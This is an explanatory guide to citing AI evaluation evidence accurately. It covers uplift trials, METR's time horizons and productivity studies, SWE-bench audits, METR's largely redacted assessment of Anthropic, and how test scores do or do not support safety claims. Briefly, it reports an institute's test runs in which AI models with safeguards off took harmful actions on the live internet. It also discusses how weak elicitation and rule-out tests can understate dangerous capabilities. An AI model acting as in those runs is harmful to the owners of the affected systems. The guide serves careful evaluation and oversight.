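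After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The statistical model gives an 85.5% probability that the true effect is above 1, meaning that language models helped at least a little. The upper limit of 2.62 happens to be the same as for the main outcome, so a citer could easily confuse the two intervals.

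Other results also suggest some benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

The trial is easy to miscite as evidence about the models of late 2026, for instance by writing that "AI does not help novices make viruses". The participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They had GPT-5 for just over two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. Hong and colleagues write that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", and they expect novices to get better at using the models too.

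The other is to cite the trial as proof that language models gave no uplift. That would have been wrong even on the day the trial ended, because although the difference was not statistically significant, the interval includes both a drop in the completion rate to a quarter and a rise to more than two and a half times. Someone raising the alarm can also misuse the paper, by writing that AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed without giving the interval or mentioning that the analysis came after the trial. The paper does support the narrower reassurance that these models probably didn't multiply novices' success on a typical task by more than about 2.6.

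An accurate citation could read:

In a randomised trial run from June to August 2025, 5.2% of novices with access to language models completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not significant, and the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

Anyone citing the trial should first look for newer ones, including in the latest system cards, where developers sometimes publish uplift studies. A newer study replaces this one only if it addresses the same question. A study of whether novices can write a laboratory plan, even one using more recent models, is weak evidence of whether they can carry it out. Hong and colleagues stated in February 2026 that theirs was the largest trial of its kind, so anyone repeating that claim should also check for larger trials since then.

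### Sources that changed after people cited them

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves behind its time horizons. The method had included a penalty on the square of each curve's steepness, which made the curves too shallow and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. Removing the penalty shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models. The mistake had generally made 80% horizons too short.

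Whether this matters depends on the citing claim. A writer who gave an exact figure for a recent model should replace it. A claim that the model's horizon was "several hours" is probably still accurate, since METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in either direction. Comparisons are most distorted if the writer takes an older model's horizon from METR's January table and a newer model's from after the correction. The older figure would still be inflated, so the improvement would look smaller than it was.

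The SWE-bench benchmark itself turned out to be faulty. Its problems come from real requests to fix or improve open-source software, and hidden tests check the model's code. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. OpenAI used this version for a year and a half, then rejected it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

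Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it checked could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem for some tasks, which means their training data included those tasks.

The engineers found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified problems they checked, so it would be a mistake to cite that figure for the whole benchmark. They chose problems that a strong model kept failing, where faults were probably most common. The faulty problems number 82, or 16.4% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82 without having seen the answers, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best models had reached.

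OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The leading pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has retracted its recommendation.

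As a share of each whole benchmark, known faults are more common in Pro (27% to 34%) than in Verified (16.4%). Comparing OpenAI's headline figures directly would make Pro look much cleaner, with 30% of its tasks broken against 59.4% for Verified. Even the whole-benchmark comparison is incomplete, because the detailed reviews left out 445 problems in Pro and 362 in Verified.

A score on either benchmark still records how the model did when it was tested, but it is now poor evidence that the model can fix a given share of real software problems. It is also hard to tell whether the score is too high or too low, because faulty tests lower it by rejecting correct fixes, and training on the answers raises it.

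Clauday's article on the end of SWE-bench Verified shows how quickly advice can become outdated. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it said scores were roughly half those on Verified and no shortcut was left. By the time OpenAI published its second audit, the best pass rate on Pro was almost the same as the 80.9% on Verified.

### Developers who worked more slowly with AI

METR's best-known result besides the time horizon comes from a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, the programmers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools, and they took 19% longer on tasks where AI tools were allowed.

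*Study on AI Coding Tools* (2025), a blog post, quotes METR calling this result "a snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting". The programmers had mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Nate Rush, a METR researcher, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study measured only time savings, which are one aspect of productivity.

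On 24 July 2026, more than a year after the trial ended, Sina published *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* ("Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%"). The headline omits the date of the finding and gets the number slightly wrong, because people who take 19% longer get about 16% less done per hour.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. METR (2026) reported the results in February but considers them unreliable. A negative number in the table means developers finished faster with AI.

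| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By then many developers didn't want to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. METR thinks the real speed-up is likely larger than its estimates. It also thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase".

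Some people then miscited the update too. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) describes posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from ten people, the interval around it includes zero, and METR doesn't trust it. A careful writer would say that early-2025 tools slowed down one group of experienced developers, and that METR's attempt to repeat the measurement with later tools failed.

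METR has since tried other designs, and their results are easy to mistake for an update to the 19% figure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a program run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

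### The Estimate that nobody reopened

Evidence can also go out of date within months if people learn enough in the meantime. The US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 was five months old when the United States invaded Iraq. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the estimate relied entirely on information from before UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002.

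Between November and February, the inspectors carried out more than 760 inspections at about 500 sites. In February 2003, the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, reported no evidence of active chemical or biological weapons programmes or of stockpiles. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme.

Crail writes that the intelligence agencies and the Bush administration "apparently" took no action to reassess the Estimate. He bases this on unnamed sources familiar with a Senate report, so a citer should keep the "apparently". Anyone who cited the Estimate in March 2003 was relying on evidence that did not include the inspectors' findings, and could not have learned this from the October date alone. The inspections could not prove that Iraq had no hidden weapons, and the agencies might have kept their judgements after reviewing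 the new findings.

### What goes out of date

A result about a named model stays true of that model if the test was sound, but a claim that AI in general can't do something goes out of date. Definitions and logical arguments don't go out of date, although the facts an argument relies on may change.

| Claim | Does it go out of date? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| In a trial in mid-2025, language models did not significantly raise novices' completion rate | No | That the citer kept the date and the type of model |
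| AI can't help novices in the laboratory | Yes | Which models the evidence covers, and whether anyone has tested newer ones |
| This is the largest trial of its kind | Yes | When the authors said so |
| Time horizons double every seven months | Yes | Which years the trend covers |
| A 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model's predicted success rate is 50% | No | That the source uses this definition |

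A claim that AI can do something usually stays true longer than a claim that it can't, because newer models seldom lose an ability altogether. However, a developer may withdraw the model or add safeguards that stop the public from using the ability.

Claims about what AI can't do may be out of date within months. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in March 2026, and 46% in October. By October, the March figure no longer supported the claim that agents fail at three-quarters of such tasks.

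Forecasts can also go out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted on 14 January that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. On 5 March, when METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative". People who cite her January forecast should mention that she changed her mind.

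Developers' statements about their own models also need a date. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models were yet speeding up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR investigated and estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A writer who quotes the August statement now should also give METR's estimate, though the estimate doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong in August.

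### When older evidence is still good

Some readers make the opposite mistake and reject evidence just because it is old. "They used old models" is a good objection only if better models would probably have changed the result. In the laboratory trial, language models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and newer models may well do better. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that skills such as keeping cells sterile may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading text, and a more knowledgeable chatbot wouldn't necessarily change that.

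A newer study can be less reliable than an older one. METR's second trial of developers used more recent tools than the first, but its results are less reliable because many developers avoided working without AI. Old evidence can also stay current if what it measures changes slowly. Studies from the 1980s of misquotation in medical journals are still useful because later researchers found no clear change in the error rate.

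In METR's original trial, developers also misjudged how AI affected their speed, a finding that may still hold for newer tools. Before starting, they expected AI to speed up their work by 24%. Davison reports that afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, although it had slowed them down. In its February update, METR still gave this as a reason to be cautious about developers' reports of very high speed-ups.

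According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November 2026 report found that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model believed they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The tools in the 2025 trial are obsolete, but the trial is still a good reason not to treat their estimate as a measurement. It doesn't justify dismissing the estimate entirely, because the developers in the trial took only about one and a half times as long as they thought. Even if Anthropic's staff overestimated their productivity by the same factor, they would be about eight times as productive as without AI.

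## Checking who made the finding and what they were able to see

Anthropic's employees estimated in informal Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR included the figure in its report but, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), considered it very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. A writer who states that "METR found a twelvefold rise in productivity" gives the right number and cites the right report but wrongly credits METR with the estimate. Readers will then trust a company's guess about itself as much as they would trust an outsider's measurement.

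### Four common misattributions

| What the writer gets wrong | How to check |
|---|---|
| Credits a developer's own result to an outside evaluator | Find out who ran the test, and look for a report on that model on the evaluator's own website |
| Credits a journalist's paraphrase to the report | Search the report for the exact words |
| Credits one person's view to an institution | See who signed the statement and whether the institution has published the same conclusion |
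| Writes "independently verified" of work that only the developer checked | Ask who verified it, and find that person's or body's own account of what they checked |

Developers often publish outsiders' results next to their own, which makes the two easy to confuse. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has a section on METR's evaluation, but figures elsewhere in the card aren't METR's. METR's website labels each of the 15 evaluations it lists "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Twelve are partnerships, and the other three are of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download and test.

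Sometimes the evaluator that a citer names didn't test the model. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. The institute had tested earlier Anthropic models, so a writer working from memory could easily assume it had tested the new one too.

A writer who works from a news story may quote the reporter's paraphrase as if it were the source's own words. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate is narrower and concerns how fast the models improve at "well specified tasks", a phrase that KSL gives further down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)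 opens with the same sentence as KSL's story, so the two outlets evidently ran one agency story, and anyone who cites both counts the same journalist's report twice.

Reposts carry a similar risk. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reproduces METR's opening text in German under a preface by an editor, Patrick Wood. In it, Wood gives his own "multiplier" for AI capabilities, which he says doubles every three months. The page credits its content to METR, so a hurried reader could attribute Wood's multiplier to METR.

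Individual staff members also comment on their employers' work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. She said this was "from my reading" of the policy and of a report by "some of my colleagues". She is well placed to judge, but "METR says Anthropic has crossed its threshold" would present her interpretation as METR's finding.

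A writer who calls a result "verified" should name who verified it. AI companies reported perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, without confirmation from the organisers. The scores may well be right, since experienced mathematicians can mark such proofs reliably, but the accurate wording is "the company reports a perfect score". A writer who finds a statement from the organisers that they marked the answers can drop "the company reports", but should then check whether the organisers also supervised the conditions in which the model worked.

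A report can also be described as "reviewed by" an organization that rejected it. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Describing the section only as "reviewed by METR" would be accurate, but it would suggest that METR found the conclusion well supported.

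### What to find out before calling an evaluation independent

An evaluator can be free to reach its own conclusions and still see only what the developer chooses to show. Anyone planning to cite an outside evaluation as independent should first check six questions. The answers are usually in the opening summary, the methods section or a note on independence.

1. Who paid for the work, and did the evaluator receive anything else of value?
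2. What could the evaluators use? Testing a finished product differs from testing a model with its safeguards off, and both differ from reading internal data and interviewing staff.
3. How long did they have?
4. Could the developer block publication or remove parts of the report?
5. Which conclusions rest on evidence that the public can't see?
6. Which conclusions rest on the developer's own answers?

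METR doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations and is funded by donations. But companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it model access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator in this position still depends on developers for continued access, even though it doesn't need their money.

A committee of British MPs heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The AI Security Institute also depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. One could therefore suspect evaluators of softening their findings to keep their access. METR's record is some evidence against this, because Anthropic let METR's staff in for a much deeper investigation three months after the critical review in May,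 but one case can't show how other evaluators or developers behave.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. METR ran the tests, but its confidence in the results depended partly on OpenAI having answered truthfully and completely.

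Redactions can be trivial or can severely weaken a report, and METR's publications cover most of that range. When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether redactions had affected the GPT-5 report, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed and said none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, begins with a similar assurance, but METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic begins with a warning.

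| METR's work | What METR or the developer withheld, or could withhold | Effect on the conclusions, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Details of the assurance checklist, longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report | None |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Material from four companies | Nothing important withheld, except where the report notes it |
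| Assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing |

An evaluator may accept a redaction without approving of it. In its updated review of Anthropic's February report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen through other work. METR tried to mark where such evidence had informed its conclusions, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

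### What evaluation reports leave out

Many reports don't answer these questions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard form, the audit card, for evaluators to describe the context of their work. They drew its six parts from 25 earlier papers, then scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025. A report got 0 for a part it didn't cover, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

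| Part of the audit card | What it covers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| What | The scope and purpose of the test | 1.25 |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Review | Outside checks, contact details, routes for corrections | 1.10 |
| Who | The evaluators' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access | Access to the model, computing power, time and funding | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

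The reports scored lowest on the two parts that matter most for independence. Only 3 of the 20 gave any information on how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those three mostly described the contracts of people hired to do the tasks for comparison with the AI. Seven specified the evaluators' access or resources. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. None stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model.

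Outside evaluators did no better than developers on integrity. The three reports that scored above 0 were developers' own papers, two on Google's Gemini models and one on Cohere's Aya. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes scored 0. Some of their authors may have thought their independence too obvious to explain, but readers can't check it without an explanation.

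Staufer and colleagues scored how fully evaluators reported their work, not how well they did it. An evaluator who had no outside review could get full marks for that part by explaining why. A low score therefore doesn't show that an evaluation was biased, and a citer who finds no information on payment should write that the evaluators don't disclose it. The sample ends in February 2025, and METR's later reports are more open about these matters. But the rules give evaluators little reason to improve. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 called for disclosures on integrity and 2 for disclosures on access.

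### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines whether AI was speeding up the research and development that produces Anthropic's models, and by how much. METR worked on better terms than most evaluators get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They also saw internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

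In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It could also publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but it warns at the top of the report that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions."

METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them. It concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. It includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing.

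METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the conclusion was the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so it is neither a measurement nor a unanimous view.

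One piece of evidence that METR could publish is a calculation from benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

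Anthropic built this index and supplied the scores, including some for models it hasn't released. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in an earlier system card, for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. METR's analysis and judgement were independent, but its data came from Anthropic, so "METR estimated from Anthropic's data" is more accurate than "METR measured".

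METR also guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This is a share of the extra speed, not of the research. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase is due to AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was told that AI contributes mainly by assisting human researchers.

#### Why Anthropic withheld the evidence

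Anthropic described the redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a public statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about.

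McCandlish's argument is serious, because a published method for speeding up AI research can't be taken back. It also suited Anthropic, which was preparing to sell its shares to the public at the time. Only METR and Anthropic have seen the missing evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much of it would have helped competitors. The American public was in a similar position in 2002, when it could read the white paper on Iraq but not the Estimate behind it. METR, which has read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report, found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, which suggests that the company's public documents can be less alarming than its private ones.

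McCandlish also said that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". This is the developer's description of its own evaluator, but it is consistent with METR's account of what it could publish.

Readers could easily confuse this assessment with another arrangement between the same two organisations. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of, for example, customer data and certain details of model architecture. McCandlish explained that the November assessment began well before this arrangement and is separate from it. A writer would be wrong to cite the October terms as evidence that METR could publish freely in November, because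 the November report came out under the much broader right to redact.

#### The request for the full text

On 27 November, Liam Byrne wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, to ask for the unredacted report by 4 December. Byrne chairs the House of Commons committee that covers business, innovation, science and trade. The committee has called for a regulator with the power to require independent verification of developers' safety claims. Anthropic's argument against publishing the evidence applies less strongly to sharing it with the committee, which could read it in confidence, though a secret document is more likely to leak when more people have it.

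News accounts of the letter contain several of the errors this section describes. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) and *Le Parlement britannique exige la version non expurgée du rapport de sécurité* (Le Fil IA, 2026) both attribute the demand to Parliament in their headlines. It came from the chair of one committee, and neither account reports such a demand from Parliament as a whole.

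The two sources also differ on what Byrne asked for. Faisal says Byrne asked Anthropic to either hand over the full report or explain each redaction, while Le Fil IA says he wants both the report and an explanation. Only the letter can settle this, and Commons committees normally publish their correspondence on Parliament's website. Le Fil IA appears to be the weaker source, since it discloses that AI agents summarised an article from The Decoder and published the summary without a human reading it first.

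Le Fil IA's headline also says Anthropic hid most of the report. METR was referring to most of the evidence it found most informative, which could be a small part of the text. Faisal mistakenly presents the range of 1.3 to 3 as a forecast of how much further the pace could accelerate. According to Bot Mutiny and Infobae, the range expresses METR's uncertainty about the current pace.

#### What the report can support

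| Claim | Can a writer cite METR's report for it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks | Yes, as METR's judgement and with the range of 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Yes, with the interval and the fact that Anthropic supplied the scores |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Only as METR's guess |
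| AI does 80% of Anthropic's research | No. The 80% is a share of the extra speed |
| The whole AI industry has doubled its pace | No. METR assessed only Anthropic |
| Nothing will hold back progress over the next year | No. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles but isn't confident in this conclusion |
| Anthropic hid proof that its models are dangerous | No. METR doesn't claim this, and it could publish its main conclusions about risk |

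The redactions affect the claim about obstacles most. Infobae reports that METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. A reader who disagrees with METR on this point therefore has almost none of its reasoning to respond to.

An accurate citation could read:

In November 2026, after eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic supplied the data and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

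### Test conditions and replies in an incident report

Government testers' findings need the same care. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an incident report covering 122 test runs. It counted 19 actions by AI models in 10 of the runs. The models had their safeguards off and were connected to the live internet.

Models misbehaved in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 16%, which is too high because some runs contained more than one action. The 8% applies only to the models and tasks in those runs, so it would be wrong to cite it as the rate at which AI systems in general cause incidents.

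Both test conditions belong in the sentence that gives the number. Developers' safeguards are meant to stop some of what a model would otherwise do, so a test without them can't show how often customers would see the same behaviour, though it does show how a model may act if someone removes or gets around the safeguards. An attack on another computer in a simulation harms nobody, but a model connected to the live internet can reach systems whose owners never agreed to take part.

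Developers' replies to such a report also belong in the citation, attributed to the developers. If a company replies that its public product would have blocked an action, that is the company's claim about a version the institute did not test in these runs. Writing "the institute found that the safeguards would have worked" would attribute the claim to the wrong organization. Leaving the reply out would hide a possible objection. To check the objection, a reader can look for a test of the same model with its safeguards on.

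## Checking whether test results support a claim that a model is safe

A test score alone doesn't show that a model is safe. Getting from "the model answered 59% of the questions" to "the model can't help anyone make a weapon" requires an argument, and developers often publish the score and the conclusion without it. Someone who cites both then has to check whether the conclusion follows from the score.

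### The steps from a score to a safety claim

To show that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, a developer has to establish six things:

1. The harm. "Misuse" is too vague. "A person with no training in biology makes and releases a known virus" is specific enough to test.
2. The capability that the harm requires. In this case, the model would have to give practical help that the person couldn't get from a search engine.
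3. A test that measures this capability. Written questions about laboratory methods measure knowledge, which is only part of what the person needs.
4. A threshold, fixed before the test. Without one, the developer can look at any score and decide that it is low enough.
5. Adequate elicitation, meaning enough effort to get the model's best performance. Attackers may have months to find prompts and tools that work, while testers sometimes have days.
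6. A score below the threshold, by more than the margin of error.

If all six hold, the conclusion follows, but only for that harm and that model.

A reader can check a system card by writing the six steps down the side of a page and copying the developer's own words next to each, with the page number. The reader can then mark each step as stated, partly stated or missing, after also looking in the appendices and the developer's safety policy, because thresholds are sometimes there. A gap stays marked as a gap, even if the reader can guess what the developer meant. A conclusion doesn't count as a step. For example, "the model remained below our threshold of concern" doesn't specify the threshold.

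A model may be safe even if its system card leaves out much of the reasoning that connects the test results to that conclusion. In that case, a citer should write "the developer concluded that the model is safe" rather than "tests showed that the model is safe".

Some developers concede that the model has the capability but argue that safeguards block harmful requests, or that the model has no tendency to cause harm on its own. The same steps apply to these claims with small changes. For safeguards, the test has to measure how often people get past them, and adequate elicitation means trying hard to get past them.

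### What a rule-out evaluation can show

A rule-out evaluation is a test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it fails an easier task or one that the capability requires. Anthropic has used hacking exercises this way, reasoning that a model without the skills to solve them is unlikely to carry out attacks alone or be much help to experts. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, quotes this reasoning in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025).

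If every model that could carry out an attack would also solve the exercises, then a model that can't solve them can't carry out an attack. If a model does solve them, it may or may not be dangerous, and the developer needs a harder test or a different argument to show that it is safe.

A failed test is weaker evidence of safety when elicitation is poor, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. A model with the capability would succeed at the test 95% of the time, and a model without it 30% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the capability falls to about 2%. If it succeeds, the chance rises to 44%, which is worrying but far from proof. If poor elicitation meant that a model with the capability would succeed only half the time, a failure would lower the chance only to about 15%, so the testers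 would learn very little.

The word "passed" is ambiguous. "The model passed the biology test" could mean that it answered the questions correctly, which is evidence against its safety, or that the developer judged it safe. "Succeeded at" and "failed" are clearer.

Rule-out evaluations also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so well on LAB-Bench, a set of questions on biology research, that the company no longer considered the test a valid way to rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 didn't mention this and put the models below the threshold. A reader can catch such changes by looking up the same test in the previous system card.

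### Scores without thresholds

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman published his analysis of the latest safety reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint is that the companies don't explain why their results indicate safety, even where the scores look high. The table marks some of the steps for three of their claims about biological weapons.

| | OpenAI's o3 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 |
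|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Close to meaningfully helping novices, but not there yet | No dangerous capability | Below the level that requires stronger safeguards |
| Tests reported | Four, on knowledge and troubleshooting | Six multiple-choice tests; also open-ended testing, without results | Several, including an uplift experiment |
| Threshold | Missing | Missing | Given for many tests, but mostly unexplained |
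| Comparison with human experts | Stated: o3 equalled or beat them on three of the four tests | Missing | Stated for at least one test |

OpenAI's biology claim has the widest gap between scores and conclusion. On three of the four tests, o3 matched or beat experts, and OpenAI described the fourth as nearly saturated, meaning that o3's score was close to the highest the test can usefully measure. Expert-level scores on written tests neither prove nor rule out that o3 could guide a novice through laboratory work, and OpenAI did not explain how it ruled this out.

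*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) later supported the criticism of Google DeepMind by adding human experts' scores to DeepMind's chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. However, the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, which biases that comparison in Gemini's favor.

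The claims about hacking had similar gaps. One reason OpenAI gave was that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking contests, but it did not define "sufficiently", and its Deep Research system solved 70% of those challenges. Anthropic named two kinds of exercise as its key indicators. For one, which uses simulated networks, it reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already beaten two of the three networks. DeepMind gave no threshold for hacking either, though Stein-Perlman accepts that its scores were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right.

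### How elicitation changes a score

Stein-Perlman also argues that developers underestimate their models by testing them badly. He gives three examples with numbers.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | 0.21 | 0.51 | METR got the higher score for Sonnet 3.6 before Anthropic got the lower one |
| DeepMind's only test of AI research ability | about 0.15 | about 0.72 | DeepMind recalculated the score to allow several attempts |
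| One set of Meta's hacking tests | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation |

In the RE-Bench example, the two scores for the same model are Anthropic's 0.21 and METR's 0.51. People who repeat the example may mistakenly use Anthropic's 0.24, which was for a newer model, Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic measured a gain of only 0.03 from the older model to the newer one, a tenth of the gap between the two testers. Anthropic stated that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that this is because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but he concedes that there could be a good reason. To settle the question, a reader would have to compare the tasks, time limits, number of attempts and method of averaging in both reports.

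In DeepMind's case, the model did not improve between the two scores. Whether one attempt or several is the fairer measure depends on the harm. Anthropic once planned to count a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved. If the attempts are independent, such a model has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. Ten attempts are realistic for someone breaking into a computer, who can see at once what worked, but less realistic for someone growing a virus, who may need weeks to discover each failure. A developer that allows the model only one attempt should therefore explain why an attacker would have only one.

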